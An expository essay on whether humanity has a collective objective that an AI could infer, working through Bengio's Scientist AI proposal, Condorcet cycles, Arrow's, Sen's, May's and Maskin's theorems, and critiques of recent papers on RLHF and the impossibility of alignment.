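# Whether humanity has a collective objective that an AI could infer

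## What it would mean for humanity to have an objective

A collective objective is a single ranking or scoring of outcomes that someone puts forward as what a whole group wants. People often speak this way, saying that a town wants a bridge or a nation wants peace. Political philosophers have long asked whether such phrases refer to anything beyond what the individual members want, and social choice theorists have given the question a mathematical form. They study how groups combine their members' votes, preferences or judgments into collective ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in the 18th century, and it took off in the 20th with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black.

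Suppose an AI has a good world model, meaning a system that assigns probabilities to statements about the world, including what people prefer. It might then predict what each living person wants. If humanity as a whole also wants something, the AI could perhaps infer that too, as an astronomer infers a planet's mass from the motion of its moons. If not, somebody has to decide how to combine people's conflicting preferences before there is a collective objective for the AI to infer.

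### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design, called Scientist AI, that raises the question clearly. Scientist AI would only answer questions, unlike the agents that the leading companies are building, which plan and act to reach goals. One part, the world model, generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true.

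The design never settles on one theory. Each theory gets a weight proportional to the product of two numbers: the probability of the observed data if the theory is true, and a prior weight that halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. To answer a question, the inference machine averages the predictions of all the theories according to these weights. (In practice a neural network would approximate the average, since nobody can compute it exactly.)

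Much of an AI's training data was written by people, who lie and make mistakes. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the truth of a statement as a latent variable, a quantity that is inferred from the data it is assumed to have produced because it cannot be observed directly. The observation is that someone wrote X, and its possible causes include X being true and the writer's motives. Treating humanity's objective the same way would mean assuming that votes, laws and survey answers are noisy evidence of one underlying thing that humanity wants.

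According to the paper, the system would model people, including their goals, without having goals of its own. Having a goal requires "an (arbitrary) choice of what to value", which a pure predictor does not make. The paper also claims that it is impossible to write down the difference between right and wrong behaviour without going through every case. So when people give the system a safety rule in ordinary words, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible meanings instead of committing to one. This matters most when the system serves as a guardrail, which blocks another AI's proposed action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

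The proposal does not specify whose safety rule the system should follow. Both the rule and the level of risk that "we" are prepared to tolerate come from outside the system. The mathematical work behind the guardrail also takes the rule as given. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that someone has already specified what counts as harm, places any ambiguity about the specification in the distribution over theories, and leaves to future work how to build a process that would supply data about harm. That is reasonable for the paper's purposes, but uncertainty about what a sentence means differs from disagreement among the people it affects. A reader who is unsure what a rule means can usually suppose that whoever wrote it meant something. If a farmer and a fisherman want different things done with a river, both may be perfectly clear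 about what they want, and there is then no hidden meaning to recover.

Scientist AI is still a research programme. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports. In July 2026 LawZero published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which argues mathematically that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. The argument relies on distinguishing "someone claimed X" from "X" in the training data, and on never rewarding the system for the real-world consequences of its answers. LawZero's accompanying statement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states that the case does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the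 predictor, and that the experiments to test its assumptions have so far only been proposed.

None of this later work supplies a way to combine preferences. *AI Safety* (2026), which fits the design into a wider scheme of checks, describes a deployment layer that compares the system's predictions with "predefined safety thresholds", which someone has to set. LawZero's research page presents the gap as a matter of principle, in an overview of the design that starts from the idea that scientific theories describe what is and do not prescribe what ought to be. To guide its own decisions, LawZero has brought in a team with experience in human rights and democratic values, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

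### Three people and three projects

Suppose an AI could predict every individual's preferences without error. No one can promise anything close to this, but under that assumption any difficulty that remains comes from combining those preferences, not from poor information about individuals.

Three people share a fund that can pay for one of three projects, A, B or C. Ines ranks them A, B, C. Jamal ranks them B, C, A. Katya ranks them C, A, B. In social choice theory, the list of all three rankings is a profile, and a procedure that turns any profile into one collective ranking, score or choice is an aggregation rule. The most familiar rule is to compare the options two at a time and go with the majority. Under this rule, A beats B (Ines and Katya prefer A), B beats C (Ines and Jamal prefer B), and C beats A (Jamal and Katya prefer C), each by two votes to one.

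Condorcet described this pattern in 1785. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. There is none here because the majorities form a Condorcet cycle, even though each person's preferences are consistent. The AI has made no mistake about anyone's preferences, so observing Ines, Jamal and Katya further would not help.

One could hold the votes in some order, with the winner of the first vote facing the remaining project. Starting with A against B gives the fund to C, because A beats B and then loses to C. Starting with B against C gives it to A, and starting with C against A gives it to B. Whoever sets the order therefore picks the project. A rule that gives no one this power has a different problem, because the three rankings are symmetric. Suppose a rule picks A, and we then rename the projects so that A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes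 A. Ines now has Jamal's old ranking, Jamal has Katya's and Katya has Ines's, so the three rankings are the same as before. A rule that doesn't depend on who holds which ranking must pick A again, but a rule that doesn't depend on what the projects are called must now pick B. Any rule that meets both conditions has to declare a tie.

It is reasonable to read the tie among these three people as indifference by the group. That reading doesn't resolve the general problem, because majorities can form a cycle even without the symmetry that produces the tie. Suppose that of a hundred people, 40 rank the projects A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Here are three ordinary procedures applied to the same hundred people.

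| Procedure | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Each person votes for a favourite | A 40, B 35, C 25 | A |
| Borda count: each project scores a point for every project ranked below it | A 105, B 110, C 85 | B |
| A majority vote between A and B, then the survivor against C | A beats B, C beats A | C |

Each project is the group's choice under one of the three methods. People use versions of all three in real life, and none is contrived.

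There are enormously many possible rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts them by noting that a rule assigns an outcome to every possible profile, so the number of rules is the number of outcomes raised to the power of the number of profiles. Three people who vote yes or no on a single proposal can produce eight profiles, which gives 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules if ties are allowed. Three people who rank three projects can produce 216 profiles, which gives more than 10¹⁶⁸ rules even without ties. Most of these rules are absurd, and narrowing them down requires constraints, such as counting every person equally. Arrow proved that for some short lists of attractive constraints, no rule satisfies them all.

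So far the example has used ordinal preferences, which show only which option a person prefers. Cardinal preferences also show by how much. That could matter a great deal if, for example, Ines hardly minds which project wins while Katya cares intensely. But using this information requires an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one person gains more from an option than another person loses. Arrow held that such comparisons have no meaning. Sen argued that someone who ranks states of society by how desirable they are may need them. Predicting each person's behaviour perfectly would not by itself give an AI a common scale for comparing Ines's preferences with Katya's.

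### Fact, modelling convenience or choice

There are three different things one might say about humanity's objective in the light of such cases, and different evidence would count for each.

The collective objective is a *fact* if individuals' attitudes and circumstances fix one answer without a further value judgment. Compare a jury. A defendant either committed the crime or did not, whatever the jurors think, and their votes are evidence about which is true. If preferences worked the same way, those of Ines, Jamal and Katya would be fallible evidence about one thing, and a good enough statistician could infer what it was. But it is hard to say what that thing would be. Katya's wish to see C funded does not look like a mistaken report about something else. The factual view could still be right if a group can have an objective in some other way, such as through shared institutions or commitments.

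A collective objective is a *modelling convenience* if one summary variable helps prediction but another would work as well. A political scientist might find that a single score for the public mood predicts next year's legislation. This would be a real discovery, and it would be reasonable to include the score in the AI's world model. But if two regional scores predict the legislation equally well, the success of the single score is no reason to think that the nation has one mind or that the score represents anyone's aim.

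Humanity's objective is a *choice* if several answers fit the same facts about individuals and someone decides between them by selecting a rule, as with the hundred people above. There may still be strong reasons to prefer a rule that counts people equally over one that always obeys a single person, and some philosophers would say those reasons are objective. But they are reasons of value, which people's preferences alone do not supply.

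Humanity's objective could be a matter of fact in some places and a matter of choice in others. If we add a fourth option, D, which is to burn the money, and Ines, Jamal and Katya all rank it last, then every voting rule that respects unanimity will rank A, B and C above D. The order of A, B and C remains as contested as before. The collective objective would then be a ranking with gaps, and how much of what people care about falls into the agreed part is an empirical question.

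Even a unanimous preference can be a poor guide to what a group wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chances of winning. No single estimate of the odds would make the duel attractive to both, and it seems odd to conclude that the pair really want to fight. The problem arises because the outcome is uncertain. When everyone knows what each option will bring, a unanimous preference is much harder to dispute, and it is the best candidate for a fact about what a group wants.

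### Predicting a procedure and choosing one

Much of the appeal of asking an AI what humanity wants comes from confusing that question with a prediction about what people would choose. The result of a referendum held tomorrow, for example, is something a good world model might predict better than pollsters do. The question has a right answer once somebody has fixed the wording, the electorate and the method of counting. A published forecast can change the vote, but Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for the probability on the supposition that the AI's output has no influence on events. An AI could also predict what a thousand randomly chosen people would recommend after a year of discussion. That would be harder to estimate, but it would still be a forecast about a specified event.

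Predicting what each procedure would select does not show which procedure yields humanity's objective. In the case of the hundred people, the AI can predict with certainty that voting for favourites would select A, the Borda count would select B, and the two-stage vote would select C. All three predictions are true, but they do not help determine which project the group wants.

People also have preferences about procedures, and the AI could predict those. If all hundred favoured the Borda count, their agreement would be a good reason to use it. If they disagreed, somebody would face the same problem of choosing a procedure, this time for combining their views about procedures.

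What if someone puts the question to Scientist AI anyway? Consider two theories that contain exactly the same hundred rankings and the same predictions about everything anyone will do. They differ in one sentence: in the first, humanity's objective is A, and in the second it is B. By the weighting rule described earlier, the ratio of their weights is

weight of first / weight of second = (prior of first / prior of second) × (probability of data under first / probability of data under second).

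The last factor is 1 because the theories make the same predictions, and it stays at 1 however much data comes in. The 2024 proofs by Bengio and colleagues that the true theory eventually dominates its rivals don't apply here, because they assume that no two theories predict exactly the same observations. The theories' relative weight therefore depends only on their priors, which depend on length. If the first theory were ten bits shorter, it would get 1,024 times the weight of the second, for a reason that has nothing to do with what people want. A theory that left out the extra sentence would be shorter still.

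The factual view could avoid this result by showing that the sentence does affect what one should expect to observe. Otherwise, somebody has to give the sentence a meaning by defining "humanity's objective", which makes the question answerable. For the hundred people, the answer is B if the objective is defined as the winner of a Borda count among all living people, and A if it is defined as the option that the most people rank first.

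## Impossibility and uniqueness theorems for rankings

The three procedures in the last section disagreed about a hundred people whose majorities formed a cycle, but procedures can disagree even without a cycle. In a well-known example with 55 voters, five options and no majority cycle, five ordinary voting rules produce five different winners.

### Fifty-five ballots

Each voter ranks all five options from best to worst.

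| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| E, C, D, B, A | 2 |
| E, B, D, C, A | 4 |
| D, C, E, B, A | 9 |
| C, B, E, D, A | 10 |
| B, E, D, C, A | 12 |
| A, D, E, C, B | 18 |

Plurality voting counts only first choices. A wins with 18 votes, against 12 for B, 10 for C, 9 for D and 6 for E. If the two leaders meet in a runoff, B beats A by 37 to 18, because everyone except A's 18 supporters ranks A last.

Instant runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first places, passes each of its ballots to the next surviving option on that ballot, and repeats. E is eliminated first. Four of its ballots pass to B and two to C, which leaves A with 18, B with 16, C with 12 and D with 9. D is eliminated next, and its nine ballots pass to C, which then has 21. B is now last, so its 16 ballots also pass to C, and C beats A by 37 to 18.

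With five options, a first place is worth four points under the Borda count. The two leading totals are

D: 18×3 + 12×2 + 10×1 + 9×4 + 4×2 + 2×2 = 136

E: 18×2 + 12×3 + 10×2 + 9×2 + 4×4 + 2×4 = 134

Under the Borda count, D wins with 136 points, followed by E with 134, C with 107, B with 101 and A with 72. But E is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other candidate head-to-head: A by 37 to 18, B by 33 to 22, C by 36 to 19 and D by 28 to 27. The majority ranking is E, D, C, B, A, the reverse of the ranking by first-place votes.

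Writers usually credit the example to Joseph Malkevitch, a mathematician at York College in New York. His *Making Voting Equitable* (2022) works through all five counts, though it misprints the contest between D and E as 37 to 18. He had set students a puzzle with 55 voters and five choices in *Who Should Win This Election* (1999), but the ballots are older. The mathematician John Allen Paulos used them in a Deseret News column, *which demo won depends on method*, with the 1992 Democratic presidential candidates as the choices. He credited William F. Lucas as well as Malkevitch, so Lucas may deserve part of the credit. Wiseman, who writes on electoral systems, later adapted the example so that six methods elect six different winners with only twelve voters.

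The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* points out that one can give an appealing explanation for each of the five methods. It also mentions a sixth, due to the psychologist Clyde Coombs, which repeatedly removes the option with the most last-place rankings and here elects E. E therefore wins under two of the six methods, but counting methods shouldn't decide the matter, because anyone can invent more.

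### Arrow's theorem

Arrow listed conditions that a good method should meet and asked which methods meet them all. We write x ≻ᵢ y when person i prefers x to y, x ≻ y when the collective ranking puts x above y, and x ≿ y when it puts x at least as high as y. For simplicity, we assume no individual is indifferent between two options. A prime marks a second profile.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
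|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every profile | F(≻₁, …, ≻ₙ) exists for all rankings ≻₁, …, ≻ₙ |
| Ordering | The result is a complete and consistent ranking | x ≿ y or y ≿ x; if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z |
| Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, x ranks above y | If x ≻ᵢ y for every i, then x ≻ y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | How x ranks against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y | If x ≻ᵢ y ⇔ x ≻ᵢ′ y for every i, then x ≿ y ⇔ x ≿′ y |
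| No dictator | Nobody's preferences always prevail | There is no i such that, in every profile and for all x and y, x ≻ᵢ y implies x ≻ y |

Arrow proved that with two or more people and three or more options, no rule meets all five.

Most of these conditions are weak requirements, and IIA is the one most responsible for the impossibility. It is usually defended on the grounds that it prevents spoilers. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, in which 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality voting although 60% prefer Kasich to him. Plurality voting violates IIA because Kasich would win if the Rubio supporters moved Rubio to the bottom of their ballots, even though no one would have changed their ranking of Trump and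 Kasich.

The Borda count does too. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison teaching page, E would win the Borda count in the 55-ballot example if C dropped out. E would then have 98 points and D would have 93. C ranks between D and E on nine ballots that favour D and only two that favour E, so its presence widens D's margin on more ballots than it widens E's.

The proof of the theorem uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if, for every x and y, the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members prefer x to y, whatever anyone else prefers. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is decisive. The proof then narrows the decisive group in three steps.

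1. A group that once gets its way against everyone else always gets its way. Suppose that all the members of group G prefer x to y, all the others prefer y to x, and the collective ranking puts x above y. By IIA, it must do so whenever people divide like this over x and y. Now bring in a third option, z. Let the members of G rank x, y, z, and let all the others put y above both x and z. The collective ranking has x above y, because G gets its way there, and y above z, because everyone agrees. It must then have x above z. Nothing was assumed about how the others rank x against z, so by IIA the group gets x above z regardless of their views. The same reasoning with other options extends the group's power to every pair.

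2. Any decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. Split it into two parts. Give the first part Ines's ranking from the previous section (A, B, C), the second part Jamal's (B, C, A), and everyone outside the group Katya's (C, A, B). Both parts prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts B above A, the second part has got its way against everyone else, since only its members prefer B to A. If it does not, A is at least level with B and hence above C, and the first part has got its way against everyone else, since only its members prefer A to C. Either way, one of the two parts is decisive by step 1.

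3. Repeat the split. With a finite population, the process ends with a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator. Splitting into halves takes eight billion people down to one in 33 rounds.

Step 2 relies on Condorcet's three rankings. The rest of the proof uses IIA to extend the result from one profile to all the others.

### Misreporting and private rights

Two later theorems have the same form but start from different conditions.

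Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved, in 1973 and 1975, that if a rule picks a single winner and at least three options can win, then either the rule has a dictator or someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking. In the 55 ballots, D beats E by two points in the Borda count. One of the twelve people whose true ranking is B, E, D, C, A could instead report E, B, C, A, D. That adds a point to E and takes two from D, so E wins by 135 to 134, and this voter prefers E to D.

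The theorem is about collecting preferences, so it would be a serious obstacle to a global poll on what AI should do. Misreporting would not affect an AI that somehow already knew everyone's true rankings, but the AI would still have to combine them.

Sen's liberal paradox, from 1970, drops IIA and requires only a choice of acceptable options, not a collective ranking. Sen imagined a prudish man and a lewd man with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Suppose each man has the right to choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. The prude would choose nobody, which rules out his reading it. The lewd man would choose to read it, which rules out nobody reading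 it. The only remaining option is for the lewd man to read it, but both men would rather the prude did.

More generally, no rule can choose an acceptable option for every profile of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each decide between some pair of options. The conflict depends on people having strong preferences about other people's private business, and it would disappear if the prude cared only about his own reading.

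### Whether impossibility removes the objective

William Riker, a political scientist, took Arrow's theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. For several reasons, the lack of a rule that meets every reasonable condition doesn't imply the further claim that there is no such thing as what the group wants.

Arrow showed that no rule for aggregating rankings can meet all of his conditions together, but a rule can still meet most of them. The Borda count meets all of them except IIA. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except ordering, and in the 55-ballot example it does produce a consistent ranking. Anyone who believes humanity has an objective can therefore reply that it violates one of Arrow's conditions, and the argument then has to be about that condition.

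IIA restricts how a rule's rankings can differ between profiles. Humanity at a given moment has just one profile, so a single ranking put forward as the objective of the people now alive cannot break IIA by itself. Economists have proved similar impossibility results for single profiles with enough variety in them, but these results replace IIA with another demanding condition: if exactly the same people prefer x to y as prefer z to w, the collective ranking must treat the two pairs alike. Someone who thinks it matters how much people care will reject this condition too, because the same people may care a great deal about x and y and hardly at all about z and w.

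One could also drop the requirement that the ranking be complete. The previous section allowed for a collective objective with gaps, and a group might agree on what to avoid without ranking everything else.

The previous section gave a better argument against a factual objective, and it does not depend on any of Arrow's conditions. Several defensible rules can give different results for the same profile, as they do for the 55 ballots. When that happens, the rankings alone do not determine what the group wants.

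The word "defensible" carries the weight here. A firm believer in Condorcet's method will say that E is what the 55 people want and that the other four answers are mistakes. That is a coherent position, but it needs a reason for preferring the method, and the ballots do not contain one. D's supporters can reply that only six people put E first, that D stands higher on the average ballot, and that E's victory over D rests on a single vote. (One might also treat the ballots as noisy evidence of a correct ranking, but that requires a noise model, an assumption about how people's judgments scatter around the truth.)

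Some of the options are still easier to defend than others. D and E each beat A, B and C head to head, and each scores more Borda points than any of those three. A person could reasonably dismiss A, which two-thirds of the voters rank last, and see the real dispute as one between D and E. Yet A would win under plurality voting, the usual method in much of the world, including Britain and the United States. The example is contrived, so it doesn't show how often real preferences produce such disagreements, which is an empirical question.

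### Two impossibility arguments about AI

Developers commonly train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a scoring function called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the AI learns to produce outputs that score well. When people disagree, the process must combine their judgments. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treats this as a vote. He infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align an AI while treating everyone equally, and from Sen's theorem that universal alignment by RLHF is impossible.

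The first conclusion is right if it means that equal treatment leaves many rules open, since the Borda count and plurality voting both treat all voters equally. But Arrow's theorem doesn't support it. As Mishra notes, the ban on dictators is much weaker than equal treatment, because a rule that gave all the power to two people would satisfy it. IIA is the assumption that rules out the remaining options, and it has little to do with democratic equality.

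To show that the choice of voting rule matters, Mishra gives an example where two fair rules disagree, but he misstates which output each rule selects. In the example, 30% of people rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. He writes that plurality voting selects output 1 and majority rule selects output 2. But plurality voting selects output 2, with 45%, and head-to-head majorities form a cycle. An instant runoff does select output 1, by 55% to 45%, so his point still holds, as does his recommendation that developers publish the voting rule they use.

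The conclusion that universal alignment is impossible depends on the assumption in Sen's theorem that at least two people each have the right to decide between certain outcomes. Mishra illustrates the theorem with three outputs about a political party, which say that it is fascist (output 1), that it is not (output 2), and that the matter is complicated (output 3). Person A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and person B ranks them 2, 3, 1. But these rankings don't produce the paradox. A's right to decide between outputs 1 and 3 excludes output 1, and B's right to decide between outputs 2 and 3 excludes output 3. Output 2 remains, and no unanimous preference excludes it because B likes it best. If B's ranking were 1, 2, 3, the two rights would still exclude outputs 1 and 3, but both people would prefer output 1 to output 2, so every output would be excluded and the paradox would occur.

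Even with the example repaired, it's unclear whether the rights assumption fits a chatbot. Sen illustrated it with the colour of a person's own walls, but if one model gives everybody the same answer, that answer may be nobody's private business. If users can each adjust their own assistant, a conflict of Sen's kind appears only when people care strongly about other people's assistants. Sen's theorem also doesn't imply Mishra's claim that any AI trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorem shows that something must go wrong for at least one possible profile of preferences, and it allows a rule to respect one person's rights in every profile.

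In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that no single AI can be morally aligned with all cultures. In their model, each cultural group judges every action in a given situation to be either acceptable or unacceptable, and an AI is universally aligned if it only takes actions that every group accepts. The paper concludes that universal alignment is impossible if each group's judgments are internally consistent, two groups sometimes disagree about an action, and the AI is not allowed to avoid the disagreement by doing nothing of substance.

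These assumptions are too weak to support that conclusion. Suppose that one group accepts serving pork at a public lunch, another does not, and both accept lentils. The groups disagree about an action, but an AI that serves lentils satisfies both. The conclusion requires a situation in which no available action is acceptable to every group. Habib and colleagues describe the groups' requirements as sometimes irreconcilable, so they may have had this in mind, but once one assumes such a situation, the result follows immediately, without a theorem about voting. Anthropologists and pollsters would have to find out how many such situations exist. The result also depends on giving each group a veto. An AI that followed a majority of cultures, or another rule that overrides some groups, would not be universally aligned in the paper's sense, but it could still act on a collective ranking.

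A second result in the paper is that if each of N groups accepts only its own favourite action, an AI that picks among the favourites with equal probability is misaligned with every group. The paper attributes the equal probabilities to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about misreporting preferences and does not imply them. Maximising total satisfaction does not require them either, because every way of dividing the probability among the favourites gives an expected total of one satisfied group. An AI that always took the first group's favourite would be perfectly aligned with that group. The equal probabilities come from a separate requirement of fairness between groups.

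The paper then relaxes the model. Each group gives its favourite action a score of 1 and every other action a low score ε, and the paper counts the AI as aligned if the average score reaches a threshold τ. With equal probabilities, each group's average is ε + (1 − ε)/N. If ε is 0.2 and τ is 0.6, two groups just reach the threshold, while three groups get about 0.47 each and fall short. This result depends on the assumption that every action other than a group's favourite gets a low score. The assumption excludes a compromise that all three groups would score at 0.7, which would satisfy everyone.

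Habib and colleagues recommend using explicit procedures for handling disagreement instead of searching for one hidden set of human values. That advice is sensible if disagreement is often irreconcilable, but their theorem assumes that it is, so it cannot show it.

### Conditions that single out a rule

Alongside the impossibility results there are theorems that go the other way and show that exactly one rule meets a list of conditions. The simplest covers two options. Record each vote vᵢ as 1 for the first option or −1 for the second, and the result f as 1, −1, or 0 for a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four conditions that Kenneth May introduced in 1952:

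- The rule gives a result for every combination of votes (universal domain).
- Exchanging votes between people changes nothing (anonymity).
- Reversing every vote reverses the result, so f(−v₁, …, −vₙ) = −f(v₁, …, vₙ) (neutrality).
- If the first option wins or ties and some voters switch to it, it wins (positive responsiveness).

May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters, so neutrality requires a tie when the numbers are equal. Positive responsiveness then means that one more vote breaks the tie and that further votes for the winning side cannot undo the win.

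People who accept these conditions have a definite answer to what the group prefers on a yes-or-no question, but they may have reason to reject one of the conditions. A jury system that requires a large majority to convict breaks neutrality on purpose, and people deciding whether to let an AI take a dangerous action might want a similar presumption in favour of blocking it. Whoever reduces a complicated problem to two options can also affect the result. In the 55-ballot example, a vote between A and B elects B, even though B loses to each of the other three.

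With more options, majority rule works well if people's preferences have enough structure. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line, in the same order for everybody, so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. In symbols, if person i's favourite is p, and y lies between p and z or is p itself, then y ≻ᵢ z. Preferences about how much to spend on a bridge are often single-peaked. Someone who wants to spend 10 million will usually prefer 15 million to 20 million.

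Duncan Black found that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majorities never form a cycle. The winner is m, the favourite of the median voter when voters are ordered by their favourites. Against any option to the right of m, the median voter and everyone to their left prefer m, and they are a majority. The same holds for options to the left of m. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because single-peaked preferences violate its universal domain condition. With five options in a given left-to-right order, only 16 of the 120 possible rankings are single-peaked.

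A quick test for single-peakedness is to look at the last choices, because only an option at one end of the line can be ranked last. Ines, Jamal and Katya each put a different project last, so no line fits them. In the 55-ballot example, the last choices are A and B, so those must be the two ends. Since 18 people rank the options A, D, E, C, B, the line must run in that order. The 12 people who put B first would then have to prefer C to E, but they don't. The 55 ballots have a Condorcet winner even though they aren't single-peaked, so Black's condition is sufficient for one but not necessary.

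Voting rules can disagree even when preferences are single-peaked along a shared line. If 45 people favour the left option, 15 the centre and 40 the right, the centre wins pairwise majority votes against the left by 55 to 45 and against the right by 60 to 40, yet plurality voting elects the left. A shared line would make majority rule consistent, but someone would still have to choose majority rule over other rules.

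### Maskin's route to the Borda count

Maskin keeps universal domain and weakens IIA instead. He argues that IIA is stronger than necessary to prevent vote splitting, and that it excludes evidence about how strongly people feel. If Ines ranks x, z, y, she may see a larger gap between x and y than if she ranks x, y, z. This inference requires assuming that an outside observer who doesn't yet know what the options are has no reason to expect people to value any one of them differently from the others. Maskin proves that, under this assumption, the expected difference in value between x and y is larger when z lies between them.

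His modified condition, MIIA, is therefore weaker. The collective ranking of x and y must be the same in two profiles if each person ranks x and y the same way in both *and* places the same number of options between them. MIIA still excludes plurality voting and runoffs. It permits the change in the Borda ranking when C dropped out, because eleven people had placed C between D and E.

Maskin then adds universal domain and May's other three conditions, extended to more than two options. He also requires continuity, which prevents arbitrarily small changes in the numbers from reversing a strict preference. Finally, he requires a mild form of consistency, which says that if separate populations all produce the same strict ranking, its top option must also come first when the populations merge. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies all the conditions.

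The three rankings of Ines, Jamal and Katya show the central idea. Suppose that everyone in a large population holds one of them: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. Those who prefer B to A all have Jamal's ranking, with C in between, while everyone else puts A immediately above B. MIIA therefore implies that the collective ranking of A and B can depend only on the share of people with Jamal's ranking. When the three rankings are equally common, A and B must tie by symmetry, as the previous section showed, so they tie whenever that share is exactly one-third. By positive responsiveness, a smaller share puts A ahead and a larger one puts B ahead. The threshold is lower than majority rule's one-half because each person who prefers B to A places another option between them and so counts double, as in the Borda count.

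This gives a complete ranking for the hundred people in the previous section. B beats A because 35% have Jamal's ranking, which is more than one-third. By the same reasoning, B beats C because only the 25% with Katya's ranking prefer C to B, and A beats C because the 40% with Ines's ranking prefer A to C. The order B, A, C matches the Borda scores of 110, 105 and 85. MIIA and three conditions from Maskin's list that hardly anyone objects to therefore produce a ranking in place of the cycle.

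The case for MIIA is weaker when somebody chooses the options with the rule in mind. Wiseman describes an election in which 60% of voters prefer A and 40% prefer B. B's party then puts up a second, inferior candidate, B2. The majority ranks A, B, B2 and the minority ranks B, B2, A. A Borda count gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third, so A gets 220 points per hundred voters and B gets 240. B wins, although 60% still prefer A. The minority's preference between A and B looks stronger than the majority's only because B's party added a candidate whom the minority ranks between them. Maskin's assumption that the observer can't tell the options apart in advance does not cover candidates who run for this purpose.

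MIIA alone also doesn't single out the Borda count. A Borda count that gave some people's ballots double weight would satisfy it, and only anonymity excludes this. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines Maskin's relaxed condition and rules other than Borda's.

### Whether uniqueness makes the answer a fact

If Maskin's conditions are correct, the 55 voters' collective ranking puts D first, and an AI that knew the ballots could work this out. But theorists have also found lists of conditions that lead to other rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Goodin and Christian List have given a May-style characterization of plurality rule, and Estelle Cantillon and Antonio Rangel have given one of pairwise majority voting. For the same 55 ballots, plurality rule elects A and pairwise majority voting elects E. Each theorem is a valid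 proof that certain conditions lead to a certain rule, so choosing between the rules means choosing between lists of conditions.

Debating conditions instead of rules is still progress. It's easier to discuss whether every person should count equally than to compare two voting rules with no reasons given for either, and there are very strong reasons to accept some conditions. People can also judge conditions before they know which option will benefit, which makes it harder to pick a rule for its result. If everyone accepted a set of conditions that only one rule satisfies, they would only have to calculate that rule's result.

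The disagreement tends to center on one condition, which in Maskin's case is MIIA. He observes that nearly all standard voting rules satisfy his other conditions, so MIIA is what distinguishes the Borda count from them. Whether to accept it depends largely on whether a collective ranking should reflect how strongly people feel, as far as their rankings reveal it. Maskin allows that someone might think intensity has no place in elections, but replies that it is central to much of welfare economics. A person could consistently want a rule that ignores intensity for electing a president and one that uses it for allocating a health budget. In the 55-ballot example, that person would choose E under the first rule and might choose D under the second, based on the same information about the voters.

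## Theorems that use strength of preference

Maskin's case for the Borda count relies on using people's rankings to infer how strongly they feel, but rankings give little information about that. Suppose Ann likes option a best, then b, then c. Her ranking doesn't show whether she finds b almost as good as a or hardly better than c.

Ann's choices between lotteries would show more about her preferences than a ranking does. Suppose she is indifferent between getting b for certain and a lottery with a 5% chance of a and a 95% chance of c. If we give a the number 1 and c the number 0, then b gets 0.05. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries are consistent in certain ways, we can predict all of those preferences from numbers of this kind. The person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility,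 which is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Economists call these numbers von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The zero and the unit in each row are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Ann's numbers by 10 and adding 3 would not change the choices they predict. So an AI could work out both rows from Ann's and Ben's choices and still lack a common scale for the two.

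### The information Arrow left out

Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that rankings contain too little information for good social choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he made this precise by using rules that take everyone's utilities as input. We specify which changes to the utility numbers leave the real information unchanged, and the rule must give the same collective ranking before and after any such change.

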